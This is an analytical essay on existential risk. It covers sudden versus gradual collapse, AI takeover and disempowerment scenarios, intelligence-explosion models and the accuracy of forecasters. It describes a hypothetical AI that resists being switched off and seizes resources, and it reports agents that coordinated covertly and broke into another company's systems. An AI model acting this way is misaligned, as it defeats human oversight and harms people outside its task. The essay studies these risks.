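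The figures on state ageing can't be used to estimate the risk of global collapse. If each of the world's roughly 200 states had a 0.5 per cent risk of ending each year, we would expect about one to end per year. Those endings would not amount to a global collapse unless many came at once or one caused the next. The Late Bronze Age collapse is the closest precedent for connected states failing together, but it affected one region, and the dynasty ruling northern China at the time lasted for more than another century.

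## Sudden and cumulative paths to existential catastrophe

No historical collapse was existential, since people survived every one and later built new states. Claims about how fast an existential catastrophe would unfold therefore have to rest on definitions, models and scenarios. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls such a catastrophe "a single decisive event" and "the point where we failed", which seems to imply that it would be sudden.

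### What makes an event decisive

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reads Ord's words as an example of the conventional view that existential catastrophes are abrupt. But an event can decide an outcome long before it happens. For example, the last chance to save the Greenland ice sheet could pass within a decade, although the ice would take millennia to melt.

Ord's phrase about the point of failure fits this weaker meaning better. He also recognises that dangers differ in speed. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he contrasts the small risk of sudden catastrophe from nuclear weapons with climate change, which he describes as a gradual process with a delayed onset.

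His definition reasonably excludes a series of harms that are terrible in total but leave humanity able to recover. It is harder to apply when the chance of recovery falls slowly. Suppose it falls by one percentage point a year for 90 years, from 95 per cent to 5. Humanity has then lost most of its prospects, but each year accounts for only a ninetieth of the loss, so any date for "the point where we failed" would be arbitrary.

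If an existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive event, this slow loss doesn't count as one. Every existential catastrophe is then decisive by definition, much as every collapse on Tainter's list is fast by definition. If the loss only has to be permanent, it can be sudden or gradual.

### Risks that arise inside the global system

In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in the journal *Futures* that research on existential risk had focused too much on dramatic hazards with a single origin, such as a supervolcano or a misaligned AI. They distinguished hazards from vulnerabilities and exposures. If a river floods a village, the flood is the hazard, the houses' weak walls are a vulnerability, and building beside the river created the exposure. A society with enough vulnerabilities might end through the interaction of ordinary processes, an outcome they called a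 "boring apocalypse".

Other researchers have since traced much of the danger to the global system, the worldwide network of trade, politics, infrastructure and people. Nuclear weapons and climate change, unlike asteroids, come from within this system, and so do the weaknesses that determine how much damage a hazard does. Between 2000 and 2019, for example, the yearly number of air passengers rose from two billion to four billion, which gave any new infection more ways to spread.

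These researchers add two contributions to risk. One is amplification, in which the system's response makes the damage much larger than the direct harm. The container ship *Ever Given* cost world trade billions of dollars when it ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021. The other is latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war then stopped the spraying, much of the suppressed warming would arrive quickly.

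This is a useful checklist, and it corrects the habit of treating a list of hazards as a list of risks. We can't use it to work out whether to expect a sudden catastrophe, because amplification can be fast or slow and doesn't require a tipping point. Some who take this view do argue that we should expect abrupt surprises, since nobody can know the full state of the global system and it can change suddenly. As in Ferguson's argument about empires, the only reason given to expect abruptness is the premise that the system can change suddenly.

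Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) builds on an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each new technology is a ball that humanity draws from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim suggests that a civilisation could be ruined without drawing a black ball, because white and grey ones can together make it too fragile to survive. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

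His simplest model is a system that needs all of its parts. If part i has a probability Fᵢ of failing in a given year, and the parts fail independently, the system's probability of failure is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ).

If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing. With 100 such parts, the chance is 63 per cent. Independent backups greatly reduce the risk. If each of the 100 parts has an equally reliable backup, and the system fails only when a part and its backup both fail, the risk drops to 1 per cent. But if all the parts and backups come from one factory with a 2 per cent chance of closing, and the system can't run without that factory, the risk rises to 3 per cent.

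Shared dependencies of this kind are common and hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, in which 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

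A collapse of civilisation would require much more than a shortage of metallic paint, and Manheim sets out three further conditions. First, people must be unable to return to simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have retired. Second, failures must be rare enough that people build systems far beyond their ability to repair. Third, the failures must either trigger one another or share a cause.

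The need for rare failures leads to his most surprising point, that moderate spending on reliability can increase the danger. If a system breaks every year, its owners learn where it is weak and avoid depending on it heavily. If they spend just enough to make it break once in 30 years, other people will build on it in the meantime, and the eventual failure will bring down much more. Each firm also has a reason to spend too little, because it can lose no more than its own business, while its failure may harm many others.

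Manheim says the hypothesis would be wrong if new technology favoured robustness in every critical system, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if engineers learned to find weaknesses before they caused harm. All three seem possible. Computer networks are already less fragile than the simple model suggests, because engineers designed them to survive the failure of individual parts.

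The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than it looks. Even if fragility never increases, a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000. The hypothesis would be more useful with an estimate of how fast fragility is growing. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, but his evidence consists of examples, which can't be used to estimate that rate.

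If he is right, the world would grow more fragile over generations and then fail suddenly, and the failure might spread in days.

### Would anyone be left to recover?

A worldwide collapse would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. After past collapses, societies recovered or their people moved elsewhere. Human extinction would require a mechanism that reached everyone. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. The failure of banks, power grids and container ports would do little direct harm to an isolated community that grows its own food.

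Kasirzadeh replies to this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can now reach the whole world, but much weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since trade and travel resumed within a few years.

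Latent risk is a better reason to think that extinction could be gradual even if it followed a sudden collapse. Survivors of a global collapse might live in small, scattered groups without modern medicine or industry, and a drought or an epidemic that we would easily survive could wipe out these groups one by one. A group may also need many more people to keep cooperating successfully than to avoid inbreeding. Humanity might therefore die out centuries after the collapse.

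The reply shows that extinction could follow a collapse, but not that it is likely, because every scattered group of survivors would have to die out. If 100 groups each had an independent 95 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be only about 0.6 per cent. A shared cause, such as a lasting change in the climate, could make that chance much higher. A permanent failure to rebuild would also be an existential catastrophe, and it is easier to imagine than extinction because it requires only that the survivors stay poor.

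### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses about AI

Kasirzadeh applies the contrast between sudden and cumulative paths to artificial intelligence. Her decisive hypothesis concerns an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The standard example is Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no malice, but it resists being switched off and takes more and more resources because both help it make paperclips. Eventually it leaves no room for people.

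In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems gradually wear down society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local harm |
| Spread | Rapidly through almost every connected system | Through particular clusters, such as finance or the media, whose troubles then worsen one another |
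| Final stage | The AI gains power, which helps it to gain more, with nothing to stop it | Society loses its ability to correct itself, and a trigger brings irreversible collapse |

To illustrate the accumulative path, she imagines the world in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices have become easy targets for criminals. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents countries from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

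In this path too, slow erosion ends in a triggering event and a rapid cascade, although Kasirzadeh presents it as the gradual alternative. Her comparison with a frog in slowly heating water is therefore a little misleading, since that frog dies without any trigger.

The scenario also depends heavily on its trigger. Her hypothesis is that a weakened society could collapse after a modest disturbance, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a severe shock to a healthy society too. To show that the earlier damage was decisive, she would need to compare the effects of the same attack with and without that damage. Spain and Portugal restored their grids within a day after a blackout in 2025, with intact power stations and help from their neighbours. Distrust and simultaneous blackouts elsewhere could plausibly prevent such a recovery, but she assumes this without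 testing it. She also does not explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

The distinction is still useful because it connects harms that people usually discuss separately. Researchers who study surveillance or disinformation rarely see their subject as part of existential risk, and those who worry about superintelligence often treat such harms as minor. If social harms weaken the institutions that would have to respond to a dangerous AI, reducing those harms makes both paths less likely. The two paths can also combine, since a misaligned AI could more easily take control of a divided and badly governed world.

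### Can anyone monitor an accumulative risk?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that her accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She argues that its complexity is an advantage, because recognising how risks interact would help people design better monitoring. Separate bodies would watch particular sectors, share their findings, and look for critical thresholds and early warnings of instability, somewhat as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Researchers could refine the model with computer simulations.

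This answers only part of the objection. A path can be real even if nobody can predict it, so unpredictability is no reason to think the accumulative hypothesis false. But monitoring requires something to measure and some idea of which readings are dangerous. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to other work and lists how to identify warning signals among the open questions. Statistical warning signals have performed poorly even in lakes and beehives, where researchers could define collapse and count the cases.

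Her proposal is more promising if the monitors measure specific weaknesses directly. A government can find out how many hours of fuel its hospitals have, how many of its banks rely on the same software supplier, and whether engineers can restart the grid by hand. This information wouldn't be enough to predict when a collapse will happen, but it would help identify weaknesses that people can repair.

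The weaknesses that matter most in her scenario are harder to measure this way. Polling companies can ask people whether they trust the news, but nobody knows how much trust a country needs to get through a month without electricity. If several measures worsen together, that is a good reason to act on each of them, but it isn't evidence that society is approaching a threshold, because the same readings would appear during a long decline with no threshold.

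### Losing influence without a crisis

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI systems take over more of these roles, there will be less pressure on these institutions to serve people, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

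Each step could make sense to whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. A state that collects most of its taxes from automated firms can ignore its citizens without losing much revenue, and it may write laws to please those firms. People's economic and political losses reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect the power they still have.

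Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of a country's income and their share shrinks by 3 per cent of its value every year. After 50 years they receive 13 per cent, and after 100 years about 3 per cent. The largest yearly drop, less than two percentage points, comes in the first year, when people still have most of their power to object. Later drops are smaller and harder to notice, and by then people can do less about them.

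This path fits the case in which the chance of recovery declines slowly. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become irreversible and would then be an existential catastrophe. Whether it would count as one depends partly on how people would live afterwards. They might be poor and neglected, or comfortable but unable to change anything important. Even if they were comfortable, humanity would have permanently lost control over its future.

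The usual objection is that people could use AI as well. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, the advisers could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had the vote. This is a strong reason to doubt that humanity would gradually lose power without noticing. It is a weaker reason to think people would stop the process, because knowing about a problem doesn't remove the incentive to compete. Each firm's adviser might, for example, correctly tell it that it will go bankrupt unless it automates.

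People can also have influence without doing paid work. Pensioners are a powerful group of voters in many democracies, and owners of shares and land have rarely needed a job to influence governments. But pensioners vote in states that still depend on workers and soldiers. Some governments that live on oil revenue provide generous services but give their citizens little say in how the country is run. The argument is therefore plausible as a description of pressures on governments and firms. It is weaker as a prediction that those pressures would prevail everywhere and permanently, since laws, taxes and shared ownership could counteract them.

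Kasirzadeh's model requires a trigger to hit a weakened society, while this one requires the decline to continue for decades without effective resistance. The complexity of the global system does not by itself imply either condition.

### When AI progress would sustain itself

The decisive hypothesis requires an AI powerful enough to overwhelm human institutions. AI systems could reach that level quickly by speeding up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would happen depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

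Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles if developers can train an equally capable AI with half as much computing. Raising A makes AI more capable, which helps researchers raise A further. Past discoveries also affect progress directly, by making later ones easier or harder to find. The combined strength of these effects is measured by the total elasticity E, the percentage by which the yearly improvement in A rises when A rises by 1 per cent.

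In a simple version of the model,

dA/dt = Aᴱ.

If E is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if E is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra staff or computing. The following values come from solving the equation for three levels of E, with A starting at 1:

| Time | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
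| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.8 | 6.8 | 576 |

With E at 1.5, the equation makes A infinite after two years, though in reality A would reach some limit first. But after three months, an observer could hardly distinguish the three cases by progress alone.

To see which case applies today, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Another is the response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5 if they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many tests of AI systems. The remaining factor is how much an extra point on that index adds to research productivity, and the product exceeds 1 only if the point adds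 more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Their rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents. That makes the product about 0.6, so the feedback speeds up progress but does not yet sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that the feedback seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

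The margin is less secure than it appears from those two numbers. In one cited estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the feedback is already strong enough. But if research effort has been quadrupling every year while efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 19 per cent. We can't tell from the available data which side of the threshold we are on, although the central estimate falls on the safer side.

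Even a feedback loop that passes the threshold may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose that training an AI has two stages that need equal amounts of computing, and that AI researchers can improve only the second. If they make that stage 100 times as efficient, the total computing falls by only about half, because the first stage still needs as much as before. Progress could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving its own code, where a computer can check the results quickly, without becoming much better at medicine or politics.

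In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. The 22 researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

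If research were fully automated, making AI more efficient would enlarge the research workforce. Progress would accelerate if the return to research were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

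The corresponding figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is 1, exactly on the boundary. The higher estimates are uncertain because they come from limited historical data and simple models. Other bottlenecks could also hold progress back. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a software-only runaway looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Large training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Both groups conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold.

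A runaway increase in AI capability would be catastrophic only if it led to something else, such as a loss of human control or one group using AI to seize power. Superhuman AI might still have to wait for laboratory experiments, new factories and official permits, which would slow its effects on the world. The clearest danger is that people would have less time to react. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that AI's capabilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Some defences are also slower than the threats they counter. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

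There is already some evidence that developers can lose control of AI systems without any runaway. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence of poor containment, but it doesn't help much in judging whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

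The sudden path would also begin gradually. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Outsiders could watch such figures grow for years before the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself. But the share of automated work is an imperfect guide, because a company could automate most of its tasks and the remaining ones could still limit its progress.

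Measuring the feedback itself would be more informative. Both groups of researchers ask for data on how fast algorithms improve and how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such data, because companies use their newest AI internally before anyone outside sees it. Almost no public data exist on how much computing the companies use for AI systems that do research, so outsiders can't tell how far the true product is from 1.

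## How well forecasters do in complex systems

A numerical estimate of the risk of collapse is a forecast, so it helps to know how accurate similar forecasts have been. For several decades, researchers have scored predictions about politics, wars, families and technology. Forecasters do much better at some tasks than at others, even within one field.

### Fragility, frequency and timing

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares political forecasting to an engineer's assessment of houses on a hillside. The engineer can estimate how quickly the risk of a slide grows, given the steepness of the hill, the depth of the foundations and the severity of the storms, but can't say exactly when a house will slide. With records from enough hillsides, the engineer could also estimate how many houses in a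 district will slide over ten years.

It is usually easiest to judge whether a house is fragile and hardest to predict the day it will slide, because predicting the day also requires forecasting the storm. Estimating how many houses will slide requires a long record and fairly stable conditions. Insurers have both for car accidents, but nobody has them for great wars.

### Political experts over 25 years

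The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting roughly 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the questions concerned the next one to five years. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and often failed to beat a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular summary that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They add that the main study had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

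Tetlock had also asked small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some longer-range questions. They estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to openly declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. He could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 to everyone else's 0.092.

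In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers used the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfection) to measure how well forecasters told the cases that later changed from those that did not:

| Forecast | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

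They suggest that expertise helps when a process has regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. To build a nuclear bomb, a state needs certain materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to check in the same way.

The nuclear result is impressive for a 25-year forecast, but it depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists also gave an average probability of 52 per cent to Iran, which had made no such declaration by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists' advantage would have vanished if a nuclear Iran had set off a chain reaction in the region. Forecasters could also answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3 per cent had to answer zero, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Most estimates of the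 probability of global catastrophe fall between zero and 10 per cent, where this scale had no options.

Because these questions had a 25-year window, they mostly tested whether people could recognise a country at risk. Someone could score well without foreseeing that India and Pakistan would both test nuclear weapons in 1998.

### What better data can't fix

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how far extra information improves forecasts about individual cases. They gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They also gave the teams six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict the same outcomes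 for the rest.

The measure of success was R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a model with four variables. The errors were largest for families that had suffered an eviction or a layoff, which are the cases an early warning would be meant to catch.

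The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Agreement between forecasters who share the same data is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

These results cover six outcomes in one study, and a low score doesn't show whether the models lacked information or chance played a large part. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate the two. They used 852 million Twitter messages from February 2015 to predict how often other users would pass each one on. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48. The sender's past success alone predicted this almost as well as all the other variables combined. The content of the message was nearly useless for prediction.

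They then simulated messages spreading through an artificial network of seven million users, where they knew everything a forecaster could know beforehand. When all messages were equally infectious, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15 per cent around its average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each message. More infectious messages produced larger cascades, whose sizes also varied more by chance. In a separate test, errors in estimating infectiousness lowered R² further.

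The ceiling of 0.60 applies only to this model, and other systems will have higher or lower ones. But the simulation is good evidence that some forecasts would fail even with perfect information about the starting conditions. An earlier Twitter model, which Martin and colleagues discuss, had an R² of only about 0.34 for single messages, but its predictions averaged over many messages matched the average outcomes almost perfectly. A forecaster can therefore know the average size of a certain kind of cascade and still be unable to predict the size of the next one with much accuracy.

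Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) reports strong results in predicting whether cascades that had already reached a given size would outgrow the typical final size for cascades that got that far. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking", because the forecaster sees the beginning of the event. Such forecasts could help someone contain a cascade that takes weeks, but they would have been little use to grid operators in Spain, who had 27 seconds to act.

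### New wars and old wars

Wars show the same contrast between starting and continuing. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, examined monthly records of deaths in armed conflict for about 190 countries. The chance that fighting resumes in the next month is close to 40 per cent just after it stops, but about 0.2 per cent after more than ten years of peace. Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous conflict, so a forecaster who named only the countries recently at war would identify most outbreaks.

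That share is a little misleading, because Mueller and Rauh count any death after a month without deaths as a new outbreak. A long war with one such month in the middle counts as two outbreaks, and the second is easy to predict.

The low risk in peaceful countries makes useful warnings very hard to produce. If the risk of an outbreak is 0.2 per cent a month, a detector that caught 80 per cent of coming outbreaks and raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the other months would be right in fewer than one alarm in a hundred. Mueller and Rauh found that a model trained on more than four million newspaper articles could still detect some of the risk in countries without recent violence. Part of the signal was a fall in some subjects' share of the news before a conflict began.

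Contests are a fairer test because entrants must submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which teams forecast changes in the level of violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Most of the models were less accurate, on common measures, than a rule that always predicted no change, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). Even the most sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

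Some models did beat the simple rule. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo concludes that there are real signals of change some months ahead, but that accuracy probably has a ceiling. It also finds that simple models did well if they accounted for the tendency of conflicts to recur and cluster.

For the next contest, the organisers asked for the probability of each possible death toll, because a single best guess does not show the risk of a rare disaster. One country might have a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths next month, and another a 60 per cent chance of two deaths, with no deaths otherwise in either. The expected number is 1.2 in both, but only the first faces a possible massacre. A forecaster who gives the most likely outcome for the first country will predict no deaths and will usually be right.

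### Forecasting the end of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in four stages from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. They had incentives to forecast well and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

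The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Participants looked for the questions due to be answered by 2030 that would most change their minds, but none they found would have closed more than a small part of the gap.

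If two well-informed groups can argue for weeks and their estimates still differ more than a hundredfold, at least one group must be badly wrong. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not typical of forecasters in general. But forecasters in the larger tournament also disagreed widely, and a careful process alone doesn't justify much confidence in either median.

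By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

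Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The Institute looked at four tests on which AI systems did better than most people had expected:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
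| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants underestimated some kinds of change but overestimated progress in some other technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Forecasters still seem to be too cautious about AI. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect further AI milestones earlier than such experts do. It is weaker evidence about AI's effects on the world, because a system can do well on a test years before firms and governments reorganise their work around it. It does not mean that progress has crossed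 a threshold, because steady growth will also surprise people who expect a slowdown. On the questions scored so far, extending the trend gave better forecasts than individual judgement.

### What a good record can show

The experts predicted the four AI results better than the superforecasters did, but this is limited evidence about which group is right about extinction. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. On a typical single result, the experts' probability was only two to four times as high as the superforecasters'.

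Even this modest advantage concerns how fast AI advances, and someone who predicts that well can still misjudge the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Skill at short-range forecasting may have no bearing on long-term questions, or the participants may all have been skilled enough that any connection was hard to detect.

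Waiting a few years will not help much in judging forecasts of extinction, because they can be scored only if humanity survives, and even the more pessimistic forecasters may think survival very likely over that period. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and another at 0.38 per cent, and each spreads the risk evenly over the years from 2022. The first then puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.3 per cent, and the second at 0.04 per cent. If humanity survives to 2030, someone who began by trusting them equally should give the first a 49.9 per cent chance of being right, down from 50.

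Forecasters can also do well on ordinary questions with a method that fails in a crisis. For example, a rule that always predicts no collapse is right in every year except the year of a collapse. Simple rules did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls. This is mostly fair for the extinction figures, since no one has a record of forecasting comparable events. But it is too harsh for long-range forecasting in general, because the nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts did well. Those specialists could work from regular causes and from the examples of several countries that had already built bombs.

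A good forecasting record is most useful for testing the steps in an argument. If someone expects disaster because AI will soon do most AI research, their forecasts about the automation of research can be checked within a few years. Accurate forecasts would make that step more credible, but later steps, such as a loss of human control, would need their own evidence. Such tests require precisely worded forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old predictions are too vague to judge.

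### Outcomes, dates and paths

Most forecasting questions about catastrophe specify an outcome and a deadline, but not how the outcome would happen. Two people who both put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent may have different futures in mind. One may be thinking of an engineered plague that spreads in weeks, and the other of a long decline in which people lose control of their institutions and then their food supply. The average of their answers is still 3 per cent, which doesn't help us judge which future is more likely.

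Asking forecasters about several dates doesn't show whether they expect a catastrophe to be sudden or gradual. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 3 per cent by 2100, we learn when they think it might happen, but not how long it would take.

The wording of a forecasting question sometimes favours sudden paths to catastrophe. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If disasters killed 1 per cent of the population every year for 30 years, they would kill about a quarter of the people alive at the start, but only about 5 per cent of the population in any five-year period. A forecaster who thought this decline very likely should still have given a low probability of catastrophe.

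In an essay on risk for the Effective Altruism Forum, Nathaniel Cooke criticises forecasters for treating catastrophes as single hazards that strike humanity at random. He imagines climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation driving terrorists to release engineered viruses, which wipe out humanity because weakened governments fail to respond. He asks whether that would count as extinction from synthetic biology. A tournament with separate questions for AI, pandemics and nuclear war would have to assign such an extinction to one of them.

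Cooke also summarises the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann's argument that researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which begin suddenly and belong to one discipline, to "unsexy" ones, which build up gradually and have messy causes. If she is right, slow paths may look unlikely partly because people ask about them less often, though that is not evidence that they are likely.

Forecasters could say more about paths if asked. The second conflict contest required a separate forecast for each of 12 months, so a team that expected a sudden escalation had to give different numbers from one that expected a steady rise. For global catastrophe, organizers might ask forecasters whether, if a tenth of humanity dies from disasters within 30 years, more than half of those deaths will fall in a single year. Nobody could score the answers unless the catastrophe happened, but they would show whether forecasters have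 a sudden or a gradual one in mind.

When the Institute asked the 22 people who had argued about AI to consider the next 1,000 years, the sceptics' median probability of a very bad outcome from AI was 30 per cent, not far below the worried group's 40. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive. The forecasts don't show whether either group expected a sudden catastrophe, since a disaster that begins 500 years from now could still unfold in a week.

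## What caution requires of catastrophe estimates

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes long before anyone can check the forecasts' accuracy. The absence of a global catastrophe in living memory is some evidence that the risk is small, but very weak evidence about whether it is growing. Many people rely on this record instead of forecasts and conclude that the risk must be small.

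### What a calm record can show

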